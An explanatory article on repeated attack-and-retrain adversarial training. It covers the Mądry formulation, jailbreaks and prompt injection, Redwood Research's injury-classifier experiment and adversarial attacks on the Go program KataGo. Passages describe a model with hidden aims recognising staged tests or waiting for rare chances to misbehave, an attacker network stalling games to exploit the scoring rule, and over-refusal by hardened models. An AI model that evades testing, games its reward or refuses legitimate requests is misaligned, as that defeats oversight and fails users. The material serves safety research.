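# Attacking and retraining AI models in rounds as a safety method

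## How the attack-and-retrain loop works and what it is for

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more reliable by training it on inputs chosen because they make it fail. In the repeated form, developers train a model, people or other models attack it, and the developers retrain it on the failures, repeating the cycle until attacks rarely succeed. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers and text filters, and AI companies now use it on the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents. Some AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, hope it can also help with systems far more capable than today's.

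The attacking half of the loop is called red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. The term comes from military exercises in which, according to *Red teaming challenges and research directions*, an independent group challenged an organisation's existing defences. AI researchers often use the term to include the repair as well. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) defines it as probing a model for harmful outputs "and then updating the model to avoid such outputs". The distinction is useful because red teaming alone finds a model's weaknesses without fixing them.

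The loop now runs on an industrial scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built and then used to train its model GPT-5.6. The work used computing power on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest training runs of any kind after the initial stage, in which a model learns from bulk text.

### The steps

1. **Train.** Developers produce a first version of the model, the defender, by ordinary means.
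2. **Attack.** An attacker, human or machine, searches for inputs on which the defender fails.
3. **Judge.** A person, a model or a program decides which outputs count as failures.
4. **Retrain.** Developers add the failures to the training data, paired with the behaviour they wanted, and train a new version.
5. **Attack again.** The attacker turns to the new version. Old tricks mostly stop working, so the attacker has to look for new ones.
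6. **Stop.** The developers stop when attacks succeed rarely enough, by whatever standard they have set.

Each round consists of attacking, judging and retraining. Developers usually mix ordinary examples into the retraining data, because a model retrained only on attacks could learn to treat every input as an attack.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) defines as the proportion of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. Some studies count test scenarios instead of attempts, which can change the rate a lot. If a study makes ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and exactly one attempt succeeds in each of 50 scenarios and none succeeds in the others, the rate is 5% per attempt and 50% per scenario. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that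 many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on rates that aren't meaningfully comparable.

### The formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, and theirs is now the standard form. Split into two lines, it is:

$$W(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

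$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,W(\theta,x,y)$$

The first line defines W, which the second line uses. The input, such as a photograph, is x, and y is its correct label. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are θ. L is the loss, a score that is high when the model answers wrongly and low when it answers well. An attacker may add a change δ to the input, chosen from S, the set of allowed changes. W is the maximum ("max") loss an attacker can cause on one example with these changes. E is the average of W over D, the distribution from which the examples come. The "min" means that training looks for the parameters that make this average as low as possible.

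The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the retraining. For images, S typically limits the change to each pixel to an amount too small for a person to notice. Mądry and colleagues attacked with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss and brings the image back within the limit if it has gone outside. The network then trains on the altered image with the original label. A network trained this way to read handwritten digits was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks in their tests, and one trained to classify small colour photographs was 46% accurate.

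If the loss is close to zero for every change in S, then no change in S can fool the network. This guarantee covers only changes in S, and it requires knowing the true maximum loss. An actual attacker finds a damaging input without proving that it is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around an image and found that the resulting losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that attacks of the same type would not find much worse inputs, though the researchers concede that isolated worse points might exist.

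The formula fits language less well, because nobody can write down the set of everything a user might type, and "x + δ" has no literal meaning for a conversation. In practice, a search by contractors or another model replaces the inner maximum, and a judge's verdict replaces the loss. The worst behavior the search finds is only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave.

### An invented example

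Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot must never help anyone forge a prescription, but it gives in when people claim to be doctors, spread the request over many messages, or write in Basque. The pharmacy hires testers who don't speak Basque, and they make 200 attempts in each round.

| Round | Successes by claiming to be a doctor | Successes by spreading the request | Attack success rate, per attempt | Success rate in Basque (nobody measures it) |
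|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 30% | 90% |
| 2 | 0 | 30 | 15% | 90% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 90% |

After the first round, the testers drop the trick that has stopped working and put more effort into the other one, so its count rises before it falls. By the third round the measured rate is zero, but the Basque weakness is as bad as it was at the start. If one conversation in 100,000 is a request of that kind, a service with a million conversations a day will fail in about nine of them.

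The three weaknesses might have shared one cause. For example, the chatbot might have been matching suspicious English phrases instead of working out what the person wanted. Retraining on two of the weaknesses could then have taught it the general idea and fixed the third as well. This possibility is the main reason to try the method, since otherwise it only fixes weaknesses one at a time.

Worse, the chatbot could have learned to turn away everyone who mentions being a doctor, including doctors with routine questions. Refusing or abandoning legitimate tasks is called over-refusal, a common side effect of hardening a model against attack. The attack success rate doesn't reveal over-refusal, because a chatbot that refuses everything scores zero, the best possible score.

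### Early history, 2014 to 2022

The first targets were image classifiers, which turned out to misclassify pictures after changes too small for a person to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a way to produce such pictures in a single step that takes little computation, so training could keep generating new ones against the current version of the network. This training cut a handwritten-digit network's error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of similar size barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86% or more, so the improvement came from choosing inputs on which the network fails. When the retrained network did misclassify an altered image, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%.

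Nine years later, image classifiers were harder to fool, but the problem was still unsolved. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that to its knowledge no machine-learning system solving a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. It also noted that one leading defence, which cleans up images before the network processes them, cut accuracy on unaltered celebrity portraits from 99.43% to 94%. FAR.AI estimated a 35% chance that nobody ever solves the problem, a figure it described as subjective.

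With text, people could write the attacks. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, paid crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a filter would mark as safe, retrained the filter on 1,000 such messages, and had the workers attack the new version. Over three rounds the workers' average score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 to 2.56 and then to 1.6. As a control, the researchers trained another filter on 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no filter to beat. On test messages from the adversarial rounds, the filter retrained over three rounds scored 67.6 and the control scored 41.8, on a 100-point measure that penalises both missed offensive messages and false alarms.

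The researchers then changed the task so that workers had to write the next line of an ongoing conversation, and their average score against the most hardened filter went back up to 2.89. Workers no longer needed to write anything offensive in itself, because an innocent sentence can be vicious as a reply. In terms of the formula, the allowed set S had grown, and robustness on the old set carried over only partly. The hardened filter was also wrong more often when it flagged ordinary text, which is similar to over-refusal. When Dinan and colleagues ran the filters on Wikipedia comments, 85% of what the original filter flagged was offensive, compared with 71% for the hardened one.

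Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, extended this kind of work to general-purpose chatbots. Their 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes and types. At each turn a worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model to score harmlessness, then used its scores to guide the retraining of the chatbots. Chatbots retrained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring replies, became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend. The most resistant type at every size drafted sixteen replies and kept the least harmful, and it tended to stay harmless by being evasive. Simply instructing a model to be helpful, honest and harmless had looked effective on fixed sets of test questions, but it made no significant difference against live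 attackers.

By then the loop had also been a proposal for AI alignment for some years. Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, considers events so bad that even one is too many. In principle, a developer could run an AI agent in every possible environment, penalise each catastrophe, and repeat until none remained. Christiano argues that this process must end if the agent is competent, but the search is exponentially large, so nobody could carry it out. The post instead proposes training an adversary to play the part of the environment. Before each real task, the agent has to complete a set number of games in a row without a catastrophe. If the adversary provokes one, the agent is penalised, the adversary is rewarded, and the count restarts from zero. Christiano hopes that when a good enough adversary can no longer cause a catastrophe, the real world cannot either, but acknowledges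 "serious problems with this approach" and expects it to work only in combination with other techniques.

### Malicious users, planted instructions and the model's own aims

People who run this loop want different things from it, and success at one of them is poor evidence of success at another.

Most public discussion concerns malicious users. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In this case, the red team does the same thing as the people who will attack the model after release, so a model that withstands strong testers will probably withstand many of those attackers.

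In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model reads, or in a less trusted message, to override its legitimate instructions. The victim is usually the user. For example, an assistant summarising a person's email might find a message telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Forwarding email is fine when the owner asks for it, so the model can't rely on recognising harmful content and has to track whose instructions count. OpenAI built GPT-Red to address this threat.

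The alignment proposal is about harmful aims of the model's own, which are dangerous even without an outside attacker. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the worry as a system that performs well throughout training but behaves unacceptably on some input once in use. In the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, a researcher, follows Christiano in splitting alignment into two problems: judging whether a model's outputs are good at all, and making sure that it never does something catastrophic. He places adversarial training under the second. The red team then stages situations in which misbehaviour would serve the model's aims and checks whether it misbehaves.

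This test is much harder to trust, because a capable model may be able to tell a staged opportunity from a real one. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* also estimates that developers could probably test a model on about 0.1% as many inputs as it will receive in use, so a model with hidden aims that waited for a rare opportunity could easily pass.

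### What has to be true for the loop to work

For the loop to fix a failure, the attacker has to be able to find it. Human red teams are narrower than their headcounts suggest. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Automated attackers also tend to settle on a few successful tricks and repeat them, a problem called mode collapse. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, cite an attacker trained against an unchanging defender, whose attacks were 54.7% about stealing and 23.1% about killing. They train both sides at once so that old tricks stop working. This doesn't help with failures whose triggers no attacker would think of or could reproduce. One response is relaxed adversarial training, which lets the attacker describe a situation without having to construct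 it.

Finding a failure is useful only if the judge recognises it, and judges disagree more than published success rates suggest. Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses, which came from two models under the same attack. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One judge rated the first model as more vulnerable and another rated the second as more vulnerable, while a human annotator found little difference. All eight judges agreed on 928 responses, nearly all of them clear failures of the attack. The 112 responses on which they split included 39 of the 48 that the annotator had marked as successful attacks, so the judges were least reliable on the cases that matter for retraining. One judge, which scores the response without seeing the request, flagged 32 refusals by one model as harmful. Most were refusals to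 help make bombs or other weapons. Mentioning bombs in a refusal can be enough for this judge to flag it, so a loop that relied on this judge would penalise the model for refusing.

All of those responses were short texts that a person could read. Christiano is concerned about a powerful system whose catastrophic actions look inoffensive to a human. The judge for such a system would have to be a team of people and AI more competent than the system itself. Debate and amplification are two proposals for assembling such a team.

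Retraining also has to fix the cause of a failure, not only the example that revealed it. Developers can check this with held-out attacks, which they keep out of training and use only for testing. If the attacks in the training data succeed less often but the held-out ones succeed as often as before, the model has only memorised the training examples. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to how the particular defender behaves, are a harder test. The increase from 1.6 to 2.89 in the study by Dinan and colleagues reflects a partial failure. Retraining had improved how the filter handled single messages, but the filter still missed offence that depended on context.

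Finally, testing has to show how rare failures have become, and an attack success rate doesn't measure this. Attackers choose inputs they expect to cause failures, while ordinary users mostly do not. A model could fail on 5% of expert attacks but only once in ten million everyday conversations, or, like the pharmacy's chatbot, withstand every attack and still fail nine times a day. A rough estimate is enough for a chatbot that is sometimes rude. Where a single failure is too many, developers need evidence about failures far too rare to expect in a test.

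## Human attackers against a violence filter: the Redwood Research experiment

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the more ambitious early tests of the loop on language models. Researchers at Redwood Research tried to build a system that could continue any fan fiction story without ever injuring a character. Christiano, who had proposed training an adversary in 2016, suggested the project. The researchers hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never failed. They fell well short, and later published a frank account of why.

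The study concerns systems that must do an ordinary job well on average and must never fail in a particular way. The researchers assume that people can recognise this failure when they see it, but that checking for it is expensive. A developer might pay people to check tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions the system produces afterwards. The system therefore has to avoid the failure without supervision.

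### A harmless stand-in for catastrophe

Redwood's system reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. It fails if the new sentence introduces an injury. Ziegler and colleagues call the choice of injuries arbitrary. They wanted a task that small models could do fairly well, with failures that people without special training could spot. No program can reliably check whether a sentence describes an injury, but Ziegler defended using such a task in the AXRP interview. He argued that real catastrophes may not have a formal definition either, and that researchers with an automatic checker might design methods that need far more checks than people could do.

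Under the definition the contractors used to label the data, a sentence was injurious if, on its most natural reading, a living person or animal suffered something at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or an earlier injury turned out to be worse than it had seemed. Illness, death and injuries that were only implied also counted. Including implied injuries caused problems later.

The system had two parts. A generator, which the researchers had trained on fan fiction, proposed a sentence. A much smaller model, the classifier, then scored how likely the sentence was to involve an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system threw the sentence away and asked the generator for another, up to 100 times. The researchers attacked and retrained only the classifier, so it was the defender. (They had accidentally trained the generator on the alphabetical beginning of the story archive, and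 it wrote a great deal about the teenage spy Alex Rider.)

### Three rounds of attack

The first training set contained 166,210 passages, about 10% of which were injurious. Injuries are rare in ordinary fan fiction, so the researchers had searched for likely cases, such as passages with "sliced" near "sword" but not near "bread". If a labeller was unsure about a passage, the researchers trained the classifier to treat it as injurious.

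In the first round, contractors wrote passages from scratch while watching the classifier's score. They could submit a passage once the score fell below 5%, provided they believed it still contained an injury. This produced 1,492 training passages, and labellers agreed that 46% contained an injury. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased successful passages, adding 12,514 more. In the third, contractors added 4,904 using an editing tool built for the task. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

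The researchers let contractors write sentences that the generator would almost never produce, partly because this made the contractors' job easier. The other reason was alignment, since a future generator with harmful aims might search for whatever gets past its filter. The researchers therefore wanted to find every weakness in the classifier, including those that the current generator would never exploit.

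The editing tool gave each contractor a passage that the classifier already recognised as describing an injury. It highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score, and the contractor picked those that kept the injury in the text. In one logged session, a passage about searching through a hundred dead bodies went from a score of 67% to 0.6% in 19 minutes. The edited English was stilted, but the passage still described the bodies.

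Surge AI, which supplied many of the contractors, found that people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI and a lot of patience did best. Their first ideas, such as euphemisms and double negatives, failed. Poetic descriptions of wounds worked better, as did passages that left the reader to infer the harm from an earlier sentence.

An early version of the paper reported that the tool made attackers ten times faster, based on an informal trial with one contractor. That person found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool and one every three and a half hours without it. In a later experiment with more people, the advantage was much smaller. Finding a failure in the original classifier took 13 minutes with the tool and 20 without it.

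### The threshold and its cost

The researchers measured how strictness affected quality by asking contractors to compare sentences from the filtered system with sentences from the unfiltered generator. A preference rate of 50% for the filtered system would mean no loss of quality. They then chose the strictest threshold at which they could be fairly confident that the rate stayed above 48%.

The resulting thresholds were around 0.2%, far stricter than the 5% that contractors had to beat when producing training data. At these thresholds, the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. In use, the system discarded 50–60% of the generator's proposals, but readers hardly noticed because they saw only the sentence the filter accepted.

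The cautious thresholds reduced quality so little largely because of the task. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Ziegler for AXRP, pointed out that a story has many continuations of about the same quality, whereas a Go player has to choose from a narrow range of moves to win. Ziegler agreed, and expected equally cautious thresholds to reduce performance more on tasks like Go.

### What improved

To separate the effect of the attacks from that of extra data, Ziegler and colleagues trained the classifiers they compared on the same number of passages, replacing some ordinary passages with adversarial ones. The table compares the original classifier with the one trained on all three kinds of attack. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

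| Measure | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per failure found, with the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Minutes per failure found, without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Injurious sentences missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary data | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated share of the system's outputs with an injury | 0.003% (0–0.007%) | 0.002% (0–0.006%) |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
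| Preference for filtered over unfiltered sentences | 49.3% | 49.4% |

Finding a failure took about twice as long after retraining. Without the tool, it took 2.2 times as long, with a range of 1.5 to 3.5. An older abstract of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* on the conference's website gives the increase as a "tripling", which the published paper corrects.

Without a filter, about 2.4% of the generator's sentences on ordinary stories involved an injury. The original classifier, trained before any attacks and used with a strict threshold, cut this roughly 800-fold, to about 0.003%. Three rounds of adversarial training then made no measurable difference. The filtered rates are based on two or three missed sentences among 100,033, and the researchers warn that even their wide error ranges are probably too narrow.

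Critics of the project focused on this baseline. They argued that ordinary training and a strict threshold had produced the impressive number, and that the loop itself had added one doubling of the attacker's effort, probably the easiest doubling to get. One suggested choosing a task where false alarms also matter, so that the team could not have relied on such a strict threshold and the classifiers would have made enough mistakes to compare. This is a fair point about the design, but it probably doesn't explain the null result. When the researchers loosened the thresholds so that every classifier missed more injuries, the retrained ones still did no better on ordinary stories.

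### Minutes per failure as a measure

The researchers measured how long contractors took to produce each successful attack. An attack success rate would have been nearly meaningless, because the tool accepted only passages that fooled the classifier, and a patient contractor could keep editing until one did. For the main comparison, contractors attacked four versions of the classifier over 14 days. Each day the researchers assigned every contractor one version without revealing which. They then divided the total time spent on each version by the number of resulting passages that other contractors confirmed as injurious.

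This measure can show progress even when every determined attacker eventually succeeds, and it translates directly into the cost of an attack. The attacks were also adaptive, because contractors could see how each edit changed the score.

The time it takes to beat the filter depends on the attacker's tools and skill as well as on the filter itself. The same retrained classifier lasted 44 minutes against people without the tool and 26 against people with it, and a better tool would presumably shorten the time again. Contractors mostly found indirect injuries that the filter missed, but a member of the research team, using the same tool and different tactics, got an unmistakable death past it in about an hour.

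The measure also does not distinguish serious failures from doubtful ones. In a sample of ten passages that fooled the original classifier, the worst revealed that a character had lost a hand. In a similar sample for the final classifier, the worst implied only that a character's father had died at some point. This suggests some progress that the measure did not capture, although the evidence is one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier. Because of a mistake in the instructions, labellers of the test passages also could not answer "unsure", so many borderline cases were counted as confirmed failures. Two labellers disagreed on about 10% of the adversarial passages, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones. Nobody measured how long a contractor would have needed, before or after retraining, to find a blatant injury that the classifier missed.

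The average time per successful attack also does not show how long the first success took, which is what matters when a failure would be catastrophic. Once contractors have a trick that works, they find the next failure faster.

Finally, the time an attack takes reveals little about how often the classifier fails in ordinary use. With the original classifier, a person reading the system's normal output would expect to see an injury about once in 33,000 sentences, while a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes to construct one. Retraining doubled the contractor's time without visibly changing how often injuries appeared in normal output. Ziegler told AXRP that the two measures loosely match two strategies open to a model with hidden aims. Attack time relates to the strategy of waiting for a striking change that shows the model is no longer in training, and the failure rate on ordinary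 stories relates to misbehaving at random, so rarely that testing would probably miss it.

### The team's second thoughts

In September 2022, Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (posted as dmz, 2022) that the team's original announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. Adversarial training had neither reduced the random failure rate nor eliminated blatant failures. After publication, a colleague used the tool for about 40 minutes and produced a sentence beginning "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass the filter.

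Another follow-up result is more damaging. When the team tested the classifier with a 50% threshold, it labelled over 99% of the tool-assisted passages harmless, although labellers had marked most as injurious. So retraining had not taught it to recognise these injuries, and had apparently only raised its estimates of injury risk slightly, which matters when the threshold is 0.2%.

The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of its attackers' writing. Stilted prose like the editing tool's would be an obvious sign. Later classifiers caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier ones. The paper had presented this as evidence of growing robustness, but learning those signs could also explain it. Passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so retraining had probably not created many new weaknesses.

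The retrospective lists several mistakes. The researchers had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so contractors moved towards borderline cases. Rewarding the most blatant failures would have produced better training data. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting tool-assisted passages, which let contractors keep using the same simple tactics. Retraining after each of many small batches would have made those tactics stop working sooner. Attackers would eventually have needed passages that looked like ordinary fiction, and a classifier trained on these could not have relied on style.

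The team most regretted its choice of task. A classifier that doesn't realise a sentence implies a death will let it through. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but this wouldn't teach anyone much about alignment. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an essay about the project on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly predicts that models' poor understanding of the world will resolve itself as AI improves, but leaves open whether examples will teach a model where people want a boundary drawn. The team wished it had counted only vividly described injuries as failures and retrained the generator itself. A weak model would then almost never fail by accident, because describing an injury vividly takes some competence. Ziegler added on AXRP that training should use a wider definition of failure than testing does, to leave a safety margin.

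In the comments on the retrospective, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 also misjudged the exploding-eyes passage when asked directly, but got it right when told to work through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this proves little because the passage was built to fool a different model, and that the test is how easily someone with the tools could fool GPT-3 when prompted this way. Pope agreed that such an attack would be interesting to try.

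The team did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, since its own mistakes could explain the result. Other critics found the outcome predictable, because researchers had struggled for almost a decade to protect image classifiers against changes too small to see, and Redwood's filter had to handle anything the contractors chose to write.

### Where the work went next

Redwood did not rerun the experiment with these corrections. Ziegler explained in the same comments that doing so would have meant starting almost from scratch, and that the team could learn faster from simpler problems. The team moved to toy tasks in which a program could recognise the failures. It planned to use them to study how often a defender needs updating, whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones, and whether simple forms of relaxed adversarial training work.

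Other groups have since worked on parts of the problem with far larger models. OpenAI's GPT-Red replaces the contractors with an automated attacker that trains alongside its targets, which removes the long wait between updates. Anthropic's misuse classifiers, like Redwood's, are filters around a generator, but they guard a general-purpose chatbot, where a false alarm can leave a user without an answer rather than just discard a line of fiction.

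## Repeated attack and retraining in superhuman Go programs

The Redwood experiment relied on people to write the attacks and to judge them. In the board game Go, a program can do the attacking, and a failure is a loss under the game's rules. Researchers can therefore run many rounds of attack and retraining without labelling anything by hand.

Go programs should also be easy to defend, because the best ones play far better than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, add that a Go program can become harder to exploit without getting worse at ordinary play, whereas many other tasks involve a trade-off between the two.

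In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of opposing stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. These experiments mainly use KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network from December 2023 needs only 64 visits to play better than any human.

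### Training an attacker against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second network to beat it. The attacker began with random parameters and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires running a copy of KataGo, but not access to its parameters. The attacker started against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

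The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It won because KataGo would pass while the attacker was ahead under the strict computer rules KataGo had trained on, and the attacker would then pass too, ending the game. Replying to early critics, Wang conceded that more search solved the problem, but maintained that the exploit was genuine because KataGo's training should have taught it to avoid this failure.

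The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result. The passing attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack

The attacker places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside, a step that the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes as re-encircling. The attacker captures the ring by filling the last empty points beside it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, which an amateur would do almost every time. Instead, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

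This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched version with ten million visits, a setting at which a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs.

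People can also use the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacking program's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. The attacking program, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another program, ELF OpenGo.

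### The first repairs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks. It still captured rings, in a slightly different way, and won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of only 40 games at 100,000 visits.

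Some of the same researchers had found this pattern before, in contests between simulated robots. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in which a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The attacking blocker never stood up but lay in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the attack had depended on what the runner observed.

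Retraining the runner cut this attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. New attackers trained against the retrained runners then won at least as often as the old one had. They won by lying down where the runner would trip over them, which suggests that retraining had fixed the original confusion but left a more physical weakness. A runner retrained only against the attacker also lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Including normal opponents in the retraining reduced this loss, but a normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%.

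### Defence by hand-built positions

Tseng and colleagues tested whether more thorough defences would do better. They measured computing power in GPU-days, each the work of one V100 graphics chip for a day. To judge how little computing power an attack needs, they defined a program's training-compute robustness as the least computing power needed to train an attacker that beats it in a chosen share of games while using no more computation per move. For a share of one half, this can't exceed the computing power used to train the program itself, since an identical program would win half the time. An attacker that wins most of its games after training with a tenth of that computing power has therefore found a weakness.

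The first defence, which KataGo's developers were already using, was to add positions from the cyclic attack to the training games. They added more as online players found new versions of the attack, until these positions made up a few tenths of a percent of training games. The December 2023 network had been trained this way for a year. Tseng and colleagues continued training an existing cyclic attacker against that network, and the attacker then won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

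In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the new attack to the training data. By May this attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers trained another attacker, which made a larger, more oblong ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Training it took 293 GPU-days on top of the training inherited from its predecessors, for a total of 3,671 GPU-days, compared with 41,511 for KataGo.

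Pelrine needed three attempts to reproduce the large-ring attack by hand against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The first attack to beat that network was harder to copy and took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. It relied on nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that the attacker had to specialise because retraining had left fewer openings.

They also found an attack that did not involve rings. To encourage variety, they started from an early version of the attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy. The resulting attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones. Giving them away only makes sense if KataGo can then capture a stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this. This "gift" attack was much less effective when KataGo searched more, and Pelrine could reproduce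 it only against KataGo at one visit. After the February update, the attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

Training the gift attacker revealed a problem with the supposedly perfect judge. The attacker learned to prolong many games until they reached a 900-move limit, at which the training program scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions it would otherwise lose. They began counting such games as losses, which cut the share of games reaching the limit from 59% to 22%. They then made the penalty larger than the one for the heaviest ordinary defeat, and the stalling stopped.

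### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

The second defence alternated attack and retraining for nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues retrained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general ability.

Every defender learned to beat the attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and usually beat all the earlier attackers too. The ninth defender won about 97% of its training games against the eighth attacker at 300 visits. The researchers then trained a ninth attacker, which never faced more than 512 visits in training. It won 59% of games against the ninth defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

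The ninth attacker belonged to the same line as the attackers used in the loop, so the researchers also trained two others without access to the intermediate defenders. At 512 visits, these won 81% and 91% of games against the ninth defender. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%. The original cyclic attacker had won 97% of games against an unhardened KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the loop gave some protection. Both new attackers still used rings. One left many of its own stones open to immediate capture. Taking almost any of them would have saved KataGo's ring, but KataGo made a harmless-looking connection instead.

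The two attackers from outside the loop and the gift attacker did not need to search more than the defender to win most games. They originally used 600 visits to its 512, but still won between 55% and 91% of games when the researchers cut the attackers' search to 64 visits.

A developer could easily have stopped the loop too early, because the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against defenders using 16 or more visits. But the ninth attacker, after longer training, beat every earlier defender even at 4,096 visits. The previous attackers probably did poorly because they had settled on mediocre strategies.

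A developer running the loop needs compute for both attack and repair, and attack took much more. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and retraining the defenders took 282. In the last round alone, the repair took 85 GPU-days and defeating it took 1,005, about twelve times as much. The attack still took less compute than building a superhuman Go program. Tseng and colleagues report that the ninth attacker used 26% as much compute as the ninth defender, whose total includes KataGo's original training and the training of the attackers it faced.

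The hardened program also became somewhat weaker at ordinary play. When both sides used 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the ninth defender, which was still clearly superhuman.

### A different architecture

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

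"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" also tested a Go program built on a vision transformer, trained from scratch through self-play using 563 GPU-days. With 32,768 search visits per move, the program played at about the level of the best humans, and a version with 65,536 visits won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic attacker, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games against the program when it used 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the attacker won 78% of games against the program at 65,536 visits.

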